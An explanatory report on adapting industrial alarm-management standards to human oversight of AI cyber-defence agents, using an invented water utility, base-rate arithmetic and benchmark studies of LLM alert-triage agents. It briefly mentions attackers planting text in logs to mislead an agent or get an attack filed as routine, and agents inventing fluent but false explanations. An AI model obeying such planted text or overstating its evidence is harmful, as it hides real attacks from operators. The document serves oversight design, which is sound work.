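# Using industrial alarm management to plan human oversight of AI cyber-defence agents

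## Control-room alarms and AI defence agents: the background

Alarm management is the branch of engineering for choosing which conditions in an industrial plant should interrupt its operator, and for keeping those interruptions few and clear enough to act on. It developed in process industries such as oil refining, chemicals, power generation and water treatment, where materials move through pipes and vessels under automatic control. For decades, its practitioners have dealt with operators who receive too many alarms, a lot of them useless or late. Organisations now have a similar problem with AI defence agents, which are AI systems that monitor computer networks, investigate suspicious activity and warn people of possible attacks. Some of the warnings are wrong, all of them arrive some time after the event, and a person still has to decide what to do about each one.

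### The operator and the alarm

A control-room operator sits at a console of several screens, monitors the plant, makes small corrections and steps in when something goes wrong. *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) describes the job at Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory, where running an accelerator involves much the same work as running a chemical plant. Fermilab's operators tune the beam and watch plots of its condition all day. They are also the first to respond to alarms. They run diagnostics, make what fixes they can, and call in an expert on the particular machine if the repair is beyond them. The operator is therefore a generalist who has to handle alarms alongside other work.

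An alarm usually starts with a measurement. For example, a sensor in a tank of treated water reads the level and sends it to the control system, where software compares it with a limit set by an engineer, say 90% full. When the level passes 90%, a horn sounds and a message giving the name of the tank and the condition flashes on the screen. The operator acknowledges the alarm by pressing a button, which silences the horn and stops the message flashing. The message stays on the screen until the level has dropped back. Engineers set the limit well below the point of overflow so the operator has time to notice the alarm, work out why the tank is filling and close a valve. Many plants also have a separate safety system that can shut equipment down by itself and raises its own alarms.

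*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Safety Centre of Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), defines an alarm as the sign of a problem that requires the operator to act. An unusual reading, such as a level of 90%, belongs in a log or on an ordinary display if it requires no action from the operator.

For a long time, plants followed that rule fairly well because hardware was expensive. Until the 1970s, according to IChemE's *Alarm management practical guide* (2021), operators ran process plants from panels that showed all the information at once, and they could often diagnose a fault from the pattern of lights. Every alarm took up panel space and engineering time, so somebody had to justify it. With computer control, an engineer could add an alarm by typing in a measuring point and a limit, and many put high and low limits on nearly every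 variable out of habit. Meanwhile, a few monitors with many pages of information replaced the wall of instruments.

*Cause for alarm*, a trade-press article in Offshore Engineer, describes one offshore platform whose control system had more than 5,000 points with alarms on them and more than 10,000 alarms in total. Other plants will differ. The article also describes operators under a heavy load acknowledging alarms without looking at them, and in effect giving up on the alarm system, which is a familiar complaint in the industry.

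### False alarms and nuisance alarms

Useless alarms are either false alarms or nuisance alarms. A false alarm reports a condition that does not exist, such as when a failed sensor shows a half-empty tank as full. Security staff usually call this a false positive. A nuisance alarm may be based on an accurate measurement, but it sounds too often, stays on too long or requires no action.

The IChemE Safety Centre, following the industry standards, defines several types of alarm. A chattering alarm switches on and off repeatedly within a short time, as would happen if ripples kept moving the water in the tank above and below the 90% line. A fleeting alarm comes and goes just as quickly but doesn't keep repeating. A pressure spike when a pump starts could cause one, and it would clear before the operator had done anything. A stale alarm has stayed on for an extended period, for example 24 hours.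 It may refer to a pump that everyone on shift already knows is in the workshop for repair.

Engineers have standard fixes for chattering and fleeting alarms. A deadband makes the alarm clear at a different value from the one that triggered it. For example, if a tank's alarm goes off at 90%, the level might have to fall to 88% before the alarm resets. A delay requires the condition to last a few seconds before the horn sounds. The IChemE Safety Centre treats chattering and fleeting alarms as signs that hardware has failed or that nobody applied these settings, and quotes a target of less than one such alarm. For stale alarms, the industry standards aim for fewer than five, and a long list suggests poor maintenance or a poor choice of alarms.

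The same guide warns that operators on a badly performing system will stop believing its alarms and "develop habits of ignoring them". This warning rests on the judgement of experienced practitioners, and the guide reports no experiment to support it.

Both faults can occur in security. An alert is false if a defence agent warns of an intruder who turns out to be a contractor with permission to be there. If the agent reports every password-guessing attempt from the internet that the firewall has already blocked, the attacks are real but the alerts are still a nuisance. A more accurate agent would produce fewer alerts about contractors, but it would keep reporting the blocked attempts until somebody decided that no person needs to see them.

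### Three documents and a life cycle

IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) opens by stating that investigators of major accidents have often named ineffective alarm systems as a contributing factor, which is why such documents exist. British engineers tend to cite the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Three publications now set out most accepted practice.

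| Document | Issued by | First edition | Current edition | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EEMUA 191 | Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) | 1999 | Fourth, November 2024 | Guide |
| ISA-18.2 | International Society of Automation (ISA) | 2009 | Second, 2016 | US national standard |
| IEC 62682 | International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) | 2014 | Second, December 2022 | International standard |

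EEMUA 191 is the oldest and reads most like a handbook. EEMUA says users of alarm systems wrote it, with input from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator. The current edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), includes checklists, worked procedures and questionnaires for operators. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that this edition also has new material on remote sites, which should interest water companies with unstaffed pumping stations.

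The other two are closely related. IEC adapted its first edition from the 2009 version of ISA-18.2 and adopted some of the changes in ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) for its second, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other. ISA has since reported that its committee was starting another revision, but the 2016 text remains current. IEC has given its own edition a stability date of 2027, meaning it intends no changes before then.

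None of the three is a law. IEC marks mandatory requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should", but even the mandatory requirements bind an organisation only if it has adopted the standard or if a contract or regulator requires it to comply. Regulators do give the IEC standard weight. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lists the British edition under "relevant good practice" and EEMUA 191 among the related documents. The IEC standard covers how operators receive and respond to alarms but excludes the management of the operators themselves, an omission that matters a good deal for oversight.

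All three documents organise the work as a life cycle, which ISA introduced in 2009. A site begins with an alarm philosophy, a document that sets definitions, roles and rules. Engineers then identify conditions that might need an alarm and rationalise the list, which means reviewing each candidate to decide whether it should exist. They design the alarms that remain, install and test them, and hand them over to the operators, while technicians maintain the equipment. From then on, the site measures the system's performance and reviews the most troublesome alarms again. A formal procedure controls every change, and periodic audits check whether the site still follows its philosophy. The IChemE Safety Centre says that any alarm system gets worse over time without this loop.

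The word "alert" means different things in alarm management and in security. Alarm engineers use it for a lesser kind of notice than an alarm. EEMUA treats alerts, events and prompts separately from alarms, and ISA published a technical report in 2023 on such non-alarm notifications, which mostly go to maintenance staff, engineers and managers. In security, an alert is a message that an attack may be under way, and it can be as urgent as any alarm. Below, "alarm" always means a signal from a process control system, and "alert" always means a message from a security tool or an agent.

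### What a defence agent does

Most security alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), a term for both the team that investigates them and the room it works in. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys 119 publications on the use of AI in this work. In the typical SOC it describes, sensors and logging software record events on computers and networks. A large company may collect tens to hundreds of billions of these events a day. Hundreds or thousands of detection rules run over the records and raise alerts. Junior analysts sort the alerts, more senior analysts investigate those that look serious, and a third tier hunts for intruders the rules have missed.

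AI can enter this chain after the rules have triggered alerts. Ndichu and colleagues divide its work into four jobs. The first three are filtering out alerts that are very probably harmless, ranking the rest, and joining related alerts into a single account of an attack. The fourth, done mainly by large language models, is summarising incidents, drafting instructions for the response and answering an analyst's questions.

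A defence agent combines these jobs and also carries out the investigation. For example, if a log shows a maintenance contractor's account connecting to a pump controller at 02:14, the agent looks up what the account normally does, checks whether anyone had booked maintenance for that night, and searches for other activity from the same address. It then writes an alert of a few sentences covering which account connected to which controller, what commands the account sent, why this is unusual, and how confident the agent is. It may also propose cutting the connection, and some agents have permission to cut it themselves. The operator gets an argument, whereas a tank alarm gives a reading and a limit. That argument may save a lot of time, but a language model can also write a fluent explanation of something that didn't happen, and an attacker may plant text in the logs to mislead it. Ndichu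 and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers test these systems for invented content and resistance to planted instructions, as well as for speed.

Ndichu and colleagues found many technically sophisticated systems but comparatively little evidence that they stay effective under the pressures of a real SOC. Only a small subset of the survey's 87 core studies comes from production use or field trials.

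If the network runs a physical plant, the SOC is the obvious place to send the agent's alerts, since its analysts know what an intrusion looks like and have the tools to trace one. However, they may not know how disconnecting a pump controller would affect the town's water. The plant's operator knows this, can see whether the pump is behaving normally, and can switch it to manual control, but is rarely trained to judge a network log. A utility can also send alerts to the SOC first and have an analyst phone the control room about the ones that matter, though this adds a few minutes' delay.

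If the utility puts alerts on the operator's control-system screens, the alarm standard may apply to them directly. The IEC standard covers alarms from "security systems" that reach the operator through the control system, but not the design of those security systems. The clause appears next to one on fire and gas detection and doesn't specify whether it means physical security or cybersecurity. On a plain reading, it could cover both.

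### Predicting behaviour and prescribing design

So we need to find out whether research on alarms predicts how people will treat a defence agent's alerts, and which alarm practices do not work when the signal comes from an agent's reasoning about a possible adversary.

These questions are easy to confuse, and their answers can differ. An operator who has learned to ignore a horn that is usually wrong may well learn to ignore a written alert that is usually wrong. The habit is a human one, and there is no obvious reason for it to depend on what kind of system raises the alarm, though experiments can test whether it does.

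Design rules depend on the equipment too. A deadband stops an alarm from chattering because a water level moves continuously across the alarm limit, but a network session has no equivalent measurement. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* includes the principle that every alarm should have a defined response. This is manageable for a tank because a high level has few possible causes, so an engineer can write down the right action years in advance. It is harder for an intrusion because an intruder can act in many more ways and can change tactics after seeing what the operators do.

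The old predictions about behaviour can also fail while a practice remains sensible. For example, a persuasive written explanation might make people trust alerts more than they would trust a horn with the same record, contrary to those predictions, but it would still be sensible to limit how many signals one person receives. Each practice therefore needs separate checks of the behaviour and the equipment it assumes.

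### A water utility as an example

In an invented example, a water utility runs its pumps, valves and treatment works through operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment. Its defence agent screens 200,000 network sessions a day, each a continuous exchange between two machines. Two of the sessions are hostile. The agent flags 90% of hostile sessions and 0.1% of harmless ones, and its alerts reach the operator 12 minutes after the event.

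The figures are illustrative and describe no real utility or product. The 90% is a share of the 2 hostile sessions, and the 0.1% is a share of all the other sessions. Neither is the chance that a given alert is true, which is what the operator would most like to know. The 12 minutes run from the hostile act to the alert's appearance on the screen, so they include log collection, the agent's investigation and message delivery. They do not include the time the operator spends reading, checking and acting.

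## Deciding which AI alerts deserve an operator's attention

The utility has to decide which of its agent's alerts to send to the control room. Process plants make the same decision about alarms at the rationalisation stage of the life cycle.

The main test of an alarm is whether the operator needs to act on it; a worrying signal that requires no action isn't an alarm. In *Alarm management questions that everyone asks*, Dunn and Sands (2020), who co-chair the ISA committee responsible for ISA-18.2, quote an official definition that also requires the response to be "timely". In Processing Magazine's *From alarm floods to actionable alerts*, control-systems engineer Christopher Hudson traces much of the clutter to alarms that engineers added "just in case" without deciding what the operator should do about them.

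*Alarm Rationalization and Implementation*, a paper from the control-system maker Rockwell Automation, sorts signals by whether the condition is abnormal and whether the operator must act. A signal is an alarm only if both are true. An expected event that needs action, such as a filter due for cleaning, gets a prompt instead.

### The review, step by step

Rockwell Automation cites four or five people as the optimum team size. The team includes operators from different shifts and process and control engineers, with safety and maintenance staff joining when needed. For a defence agent, the team would also need a SOC analyst to explain what an alert means on the network.

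The team first names the condition, for example a treated-water tank at 90% full, and checks that no other alarm already reports it. It may add a second alarm at 95% only if that one has a different cause, consequence or action. Next, the team writes down what will happen if the operator does nothing. In Rockwell Automation's procedure, the harm has to follow directly from the condition, without other equipment also failing. A tank that keeps filling will overflow, so the 90% alarm meets this requirement.

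Next, the team lists the operator's action, which here is closing the inlet valve. Pressing the acknowledge button doesn't count. The team also lists the likely causes and a way to confirm that the alarm is real, usually a second measurement. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives the example of a low-flow alarm, which an operator can check against the levels in the vessels upstream and downstream. Finally, the team estimates how long the operator has to respond. If a person could not confirm the alarm and act within that time, Rockwell Automation advises automating the response.

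The team drops any candidate that fails one of these tests and records the reason. The rest get a priority, which depends on how bad the harm would be and how soon it would come. Rockwell Automation offers this sample matrix:

| Time to respond | Minor harm | Major harm | Severe harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 30 minutes | Rework | Rework | Rework |
| 15 to 30 minutes | Medium | Medium | High |
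| 5 to 15 minutes | Medium | High | Highest |
| Under 5 minutes | High | Highest | Redesign |

Major harm here means a serious injury, $50,000 to $500,000 of damage or lost production, or a release that the company must report to a regulator. If an alarm gives the operator more than half an hour to respond, it isn't urgent enough, so the engineers rework it. If severe harm could occur within five minutes, the response shouldn't be left to a person. Companies choose their own figures. According to ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status*, the chemicals company Solvay aligned its matrix with its existing corporate risk documents so that everyone would judge consequences the same way.

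The usual target is about 80% low-priority alarms, 15% medium and 5% high (Rockwell Automation calls these ranks medium, high and highest). Operators use priority to decide which alarm to deal with first, so it stops being useful when too many alarms share the top rank. The IChemE Safety Centre treats an excess of high-priority alarms as a sign that either the plant is grossly unsafe or the priorities are wrong. It recommends a full review, because adjusting alarms one by one can make matters worse. Such an excess seems to be common. In a thesis on two companies, Hills found that they assigned high priority five to six times as often as the standards allow, which would be 25% to 30% of alarms against a limit of 5%. The 80/15/5 split is a benchmark for large plants with central control rooms, and the Safety Centre expects other sites to calibrate it.

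A defence agent could easily upset the balance. If a console receives 100 alarms a day in the recommended proportions and the agent adds ten alerts, all marked high priority, high-priority signals would rise from 5% of the total to about 14%. Copying a security vendor's severity labels would make this more likely. Microsoft's Defender for IoT, which monitors industrial networks, defines its top severity as a malicious attack that staff should handle immediately. That label describes how hostile the traffic looks, not whether the affected controller runs the main pump or the car-park lights, so the utility has to set its own priorities.

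The decisions go into a master alarm database, the authorised list of alarms. Each entry gives the alarm's type, limit, priority, operator action and consequence of inaction. Auditors can compare the entries with the settings in the live control system. Engineers also use the entries to write alarm response procedures, the short instructions that operators see. AIChE recommends that these instructions leave out whatever a trained operator already knows and use plain verbs such as "start" and "stop".

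### Four alerts from the water utility

Suppose the utility's agent sends four alerts in one night. The engineers have calculated that a misbehaving pump controller could make a tank overflow in 40 minutes, causing major harm. Since alerts arrive 12 minutes after the event, the operator has 28 minutes to respond.

| Alert | Harm if ignored | Operator's action | Time left | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
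| Unusual login by a contractor's account at 02:14 | None without a further step | None | Not applicable | Report to the SOC |
| Changed program in a pump controller, with no work booked | Overflow | Switch the pump to manual | 28 minutes | Send to operator, medium |
| New outside connection to a pump controller | An outsider could cause an overflow | Cut remote access | 28 minutes at worst | Send to operator, medium |
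| "Anomalous behaviour" on the treatment network | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Rewrite |

Someone should check a successful local login, but doing so doesn't require touching the plant. In a list of alerts from its device-monitoring software, Microsoft recommends making sure that the user is an authorised party, which a SOC analyst can do with a phone call. If the account goes on to alter a controller, the agent should include the login as evidence in the alert about that change, so that the operator doesn't get two alerts about one intrusion.

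Still, the rule about direct harm suits equipment failures better than intrusions. Engineers can disregard a second, unrelated failure because it is unlikely to happen at the same time, but an intruder who has logged in intends to take the next step. Reporting the login to the SOC is therefore safe only if an analyst reads the report promptly at any hour.

The alert about the changed program passes every test. The change may still be innocent. According to Microsoft's catalogue, a firmware update, for instance, might be planned maintenance. The operator can confirm the alert by checking the maintenance bookings and comparing the tank level with a gauge that doesn't depend on the suspect controller. If the alert is confirmed, they switch the pump to manual and call the controls engineer. If the work was booked, the change was expected and the agent should only log it.

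An outside connection matters more here than in an office. Microsoft rates its alert for unauthorised internet connectivity as highly relevant on an operational technology network and of relatively low value on an ordinary IT network. The alert qualifies because the operator has a switch that cuts remote access while the pumps keep running under local control. Without that switch, the operator could only phone the SOC, so the agent could send the alert there directly instead. The 28 minutes is a worst case, since an intruder could send the first harmful command immediately or wait a month.

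The fourth alert may concern a real attack, but no operator could act on it. A usable version would name the equipment and a check, such as "Chlorine controller 2 accepted a new dose setting at 03:05 from an unfamiliar machine. Compare the chlorine reading with the separate analyser." If the agent can't supply those details, the alert should go to the SOC for investigation rather than be deleted, because the first sign of a new kind of attack may be just as vague. Dunn and Sands report that a well-known alarm-management firm "rationalized critical alarms out of existence" at a company where one of them worked, and that reportable incidents followed.

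### Alerts that nobody listed in advance

A plant can finish its review because it has a finite number of alarms. Dunn and Sands give the example of an invented company with three similar sites, each with about 4,500 alarms. They allow two weeks for the review at the first site and three days for the other sites to check and adopt the results. They expect the team to add or remove about half of the alarms and to change the priority or limit of about 80%.

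A team could also apply this process to conventional network monitors by working through a list of their alert types. Microsoft's catalogue, for example, gives each type a title, severity and category, and some types have fixed limits much like an alarm's, such as two failed database sign-ins within five minutes.

An agent that writes its own alerts has no such list. It can connect events in ways that no engineer foresaw, which is much of the reason for using one. Its wording can also vary. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other security bodies, explains that developers usually build randomness into large language models, so the same input doesn't always produce the same response. A suspicious session might lead to an urgent warning on one run and a mild note on the next.

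Reviewing each new kind of alert as it appears would take too long. *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries* (Hunter, Henderson and Embrey, 2015) describes a tool for checking critical alarms against EEMUA 191. For each alarm, the reviewer agrees or disagrees with 35 statements, which took around 15 minutes in preliminary tests. At that rate, 20 new kinds of alert a day would need five hours of review.

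### Confidence is a poor guide to priority

An alert's priority depends on harm and time. If the agent attaches a confidence figure to each alert, that figure can't serve as the priority because it measures neither.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) argues that confidence scores in security tools are also often miscalibrated, meaning that alerts scored at 90% are not true 90% of the time. Even an accurate score is hard to use without knowing how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that missing an attack is ten times as bad as investigating a false alert. If *p* is the probability that an alert is true, ignoring it has an expected loss of 10*p* and investigating it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Investigating is the better choice whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%, so an alert that is probably false can still deserve an operator's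 attention.

Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated this rule with corrected scores on a public network traffic dataset. They compared it with a simulated analyst who escalates an alert only when the uncorrected score is at least 70%. The analyst missed significantly more attacks and incurred far higher costs. The two thresholds make this result unsurprising, and no real analysts took part, so the simulation is weak evidence about how people treat confidence scores. The detectors were also conventional statistical models that calculate a probability, whereas a language model may write "87% confident" without any comparable calculation.

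The utility should set each alert's priority based on the potential harm and the time available to respond. It should use the agent's past record to estimate predictive value, the share of its alerts that are true. CISA's guidance supports having the utility, rather than the agent, set priority. It warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

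### When somebody else has to act

Alarm practice assumes that the person who receives an alarm can act on it. In security, the person who can act may be someone else. One of Microsoft's device alerts concerns a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker type commands into a compromised machine. The recommended response, which doesn't involve a plant operator, is to ask the user who ran the command whether it was legitimate and, if it wasn't, to escalate to the information security team.

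The team therefore needs to record who should act on each alert. An operator alone can switch a pump to manual, and an analyst alone can lock a stolen account. Disconnecting a controller requires both the operator and the analyst, so a call from the analyst with a specific request would probably be more useful to the operator than the agent's original alert. Whether the agent may disconnect a controller on its own is a separate decision.

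### What a model update does to the review

After a plant finishes its review, management of change protects the results. Suppose an engineer wants to move the tank's alarm from 90% to 85%. The engineer writes down the reason, colleagues check that the new limit won't cause nuisance alarms, and a manager approves the change. The engineer then updates the database and tells the operators. When plants skip these steps, alarm settings usually change from one operator to the next, according to Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021). US pipeline companies have less freedom to skip them because federal rules in the eCFR, the online code of regulations, require a written alarm management plan.

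Security tools can make it easy to change alerts without review. Microsoft marks many of its alerts as "learnable", meaning staff can teach the monitor to accept the traffic as normal. This is sensible after the utility installs a new pump, but it also removes a warning. EEMUA covers the deletion of alarms separately in its chapter on management of change, and a learned exception deserves similar care.

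A model update is a much bigger change. Every entry in the database can stay the same while the agent starts flagging different sessions, describing them differently and leaving out details it used to include. The nearest equivalent in a plant would be replacing every sensor on the same night. EEMUA distinguishes minor changes, significant changes and major projects, and a new model looks like a major project. But a review lasting months would leave the utility with an old model while attackers changed their methods. CISA's guidance recommends testing systems away from live equipment and putting AI recommendations through existing change management, but it also recommends continuously updating models with new data.

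The IChemE Safety Centre suggests judging proposed alarm changes by working out how the past month or year would have looked with them in place. The utility could do the same by running the old and new models on the same stored month of network sessions and having the team review only the alerts that appear, disappear or change. A jump in the number of alerts would be obvious, but a fall in detection would be harder to see. In the example, a 30-day month contains 60 hostile sessions, and the old model flags about 54. If the new one flagged 51, chance could easily explain the difference, even if somebody had correctly identified all 60.

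The utility should therefore keep the old version ready to restore. CISA also recommends setting performance thresholds below which a site goes back to non-AI systems. It wants vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice. The contract should also require notice of updates, since a vendor that hosts the model could replace it without telling the utility. CISA warns that changing a production process can affect a model's performance, so a new pumping schedule might call for a check of the agent even if the model has not changed.

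### Reviewing actions instead of alerts

The utility could avoid the endless list by rationalising classes of operator action instead of individual alerts. However many different alerts an agent writes, an operator can respond in only a few ways, such as switching equipment to manual, cutting remote access, or checking a reading against a separate instrument and telling the SOC. The team would review each class once, deciding what evidence an alert needs, how to confirm it and what the operator should do. The agent would then have to assign each alert to a class and fill in a fixed template. Any alert that didn't fit would go to the SOC.

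Plants already seem to review similar alarms together to save time. Two weeks for 4,500 alarms works out at about a minute each, which is hard to imagine if the team handles every alarm separately. Hunter and colleagues also suspect that some of their 35 answers will be the same for every alarm in a system, and suggest copying them across. However, alarm standards still require a review of each alarm in a class. ISA defines classification as grouping alarms by shared administrative requirements, and still expects the team to compare each alarm with the site's criteria.

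A more serious objection is that plant engineers assign classes in advance, with time to discuss them, while the agent would assign them during a possible attack. If it chose the wrong class, the operator could get the wrong instruction, or a real attack could be filed with the routine reports. An intruder who could plant text in the logs would have a strong reason to try to get the attack classed as routine. Harm also varies within a class, since losing the main reservoir pump is much worse than losing a small booster pump.

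Engineers can account for the variation in harm with a table of the likely harm, time to respond and priority for each piece of equipment. The agent would name the controller, and ordinary software would look up the rest. SOC analysts could regularly check a sample of the alerts that the agent kept from the operator, to catch any it had put in the wrong class. With these two additions, classes of action look like a workable substitute for reviewing every alert. They would also make model updates easier to manage, because the classes and the table would stay the same. But an alert with the right class, the right priority and a clear instruction can still be false.

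## Estimating what share of the alerts is true

An agent can classify nearly every session correctly and still send the operator mostly false alerts, because hostile sessions are rare. The utility can calculate the predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, from three numbers: the agent's hit rate, *h* (it flags 90% of hostile sessions); its false-alarm rate, *f* (it flags 0.1% of harmless ones); and the base rate, *b*, which is the share of all sessions that are hostile (2 in 200,000, or 0.001%).

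A session chosen at random leads to a true alert with probability *bh*, since it has to be hostile and the agent has to flag it. It leads to a false alert with probability (1 − *b*)*f*. Dividing true alerts by all alerts gives

predictive value = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Each day, the agent flags 90% of the 2 hostile sessions, an average of 1.8 true alerts. It also flags 0.1% of the 199,998 harmless sessions, which makes 200 false alerts. So 1.8 of every 201.8 alerts are true, which is 0.9%, or about one in 112.

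### How rare false alarms have to be

People who hear that an agent catches 90% of attacks and flags only 0.1% of harmless traffic tend to overestimate the share of its alerts that are true. They commit the base-rate fallacy, judging a test by its accuracy and forgetting how rare the condition is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this argument to network security. Its example is an imaginary site with a few dozen users and one security officer. The site's computers write 1,000,000 log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Counting ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile.

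Even a detector that caught both intrusions would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be true. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alerts would be true. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness depends more on avoiding false alarms than on recognising attacks. He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, so he used studies of power stations, mills and ships to judge that most operators would have stopped trusting a detector by the time half its alarms were false.

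Half is therefore a modest target, but the utility's agent is a long way from it. A perfect hit rate would raise the predictive value only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting false alarms does far more:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 1.8 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 1.8 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1.8 | 47% |
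| 1 in 111,000 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 90% |

For half the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of 111 with no loss of true alerts. A stricter alert threshold is unlikely to achieve that, because it usually discards true alerts along with false ones, so the agent would need better evidence.

Two hostile sessions a day is also a lot for a water utility. If there were only two a year, the same agent would send 73,000 false alerts annually, and about one alert in 40,000 would be true. Axelsson doubted that the problem would ease over time, because faster computers produce more records without attracting proportionally more attacks. Ndichu and colleagues still count the base-rate problem among the main causes of alert fatigue.

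### What security centres have found

Measurements from working SOCs are scarce, and some well-known numbers are less reliable than they look. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) draws on a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21 staff at seven SOCs. The 99% is one lead analyst's estimate, and the researchers did not count alerts. One survey respondent reported a real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 in every 200. Fourteen of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives. The study predates AI agents, and only two respondents used any tool that relied on machine learning.

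Its more lasting contribution is the analysts' distinction between a "false alarm", an alert with no security event behind it, and a "benign trigger", a correct alert with a harmless explanation. For example, a tool may correctly report an outdated version of Java that a company has decided to keep. Analysts attributed most of the so-called false positives to benign triggers, so the 99% is a poor measure of how often the tools were wrong.

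The category of a defence agent's alert can depend on its wording. Suppose an engineer reprograms a pump controller at night and forgets to book the work. The alert "program changed, no booking found" is correct and has a harmless cause, but "an intruder has changed the program" would be a false alert for the same event. Better booking records would prevent the first alert, while the second also calls for an agent that claims only what its evidence supports.

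Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), did count alerts. They obtained about 115 million from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, covering 2018 to 2022, and reports on 227 successful attacks from 2002 to 2022. Only 11 of those attacks fall within the period of the alerts, so dividing 227 by 115 million would be meaningless. The researchers worked out causes for the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022:

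| Cause | Alerts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Correct alert with a harmless cause | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The predictive value is at least 27% if failed attempts count as true alerts, and about 1 in 13,000 if only successful attacks do. The second figure is more relevant to an operator who must decide whether to touch a pump.

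Even that figure rests on only three attacks, and a single compromised database server accounted for 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. Without that incident, the share would have been about one in a million. A utility should therefore count incidents as well as alerts, or one intruder who triggers many alerts could make a year's alerts look much more accurate than they were. The centre also runs an unusually open research network, and the data cover only its network monitor, so the percentages may not apply to a water company.

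A site can get a much better ratio by combining several weak signals before raising an alert. *Finding Harmony in the Noise* (Roelofs, Barbaro and colleagues, 2024) tested such a model at a company with more than 50,000 employees. The model found all 592 known attacks with 2 false positives, a predictive value of 99.7%. However, the test couldn't count a missed attack if nobody had identified it.

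*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports a similar benefit on a simulated network modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Simple rules caught 73% of the attacks, with 4,640 false positives a day. Combining tuned signals about the same person or machine caught 63%, with 11 false positives a day. This cut false positives more than 400-fold, well beyond the 111-fold cut that the utility needs. The simulation assumed complete logs and reliable records of who owns what, which few plants have. On a set of real login records, Canale's systems only once found the test attackers while staying within a limit of ten false positives a day.

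### How accurately AI agents judge alerts

An AI agent can also screen alerts that other software has raised, dismissing those it classifies as harmless and escalating the rest to a person. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most informative test so far. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a working log-search system. The sample has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 relate to the attack. An agent starts with one alert, chooses what else to look up, and then dismisses or escalates the alert.

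The researchers tried five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The agents missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The simplest method, a few searches followed by a verdict, did best, and the worst method used more than six times as much text per alert.

Empty searches explain many of the misses. One agent, which chose each search based on the last one's results, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned records. But an empty result may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected. An agent that criticised its own verdicts corrected 16 errors and introduced 79, and another that answered its own checking questions corrected 25 and introduced 132. The agents also did not search consistently harder before dismissing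 an alert than before escalating it, even though a dismissed alert may never get a second look.

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to correct these faults. One model investigates and commits to a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first model's private reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA can dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence of a harmless cause or has completed enough of the search. Again using GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts.

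The debate between models may contribute less to AIDA's performance than it seems to. In a test on 300 alerts, the investigating model working alone scored 0.917 on F1, a measure that combines hits with predictive value. The full system scored 0.952, but the difference could be due to chance. The best of the five earlier methods had scored 0.744 on the full sample. Much of the improvement over those methods therefore probably came from how AIDA instructs the investigator and records its evidence. For instance, the instructions include a warning that finding no related events doesn't show that an alert is harmless.

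The 3.1% figure also comes from a narrow set of attacks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from an intruder probing a website for hidden pages and weaknesses. Only two were about the intruder gaining administrator rights, a stage that would worry a utility far more, and AIDA missed one of them. In a second scenario with more varied attacks, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. The error rate also depends on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, AIDA missed about 91% of attacks, while the newer and similarly small Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so these error rates are no substitute for testing the model the utility would use.

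Agents do much better when somebody has already gathered the evidence. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, gave each model an alert and the relevant recording of network traffic. GPT-5 judged 98% of one set correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 96% correctly. On a second set, Claude got 31 of 35 right. Both models are newer than GPT-4.1, so the easier task explains only part of the gap.

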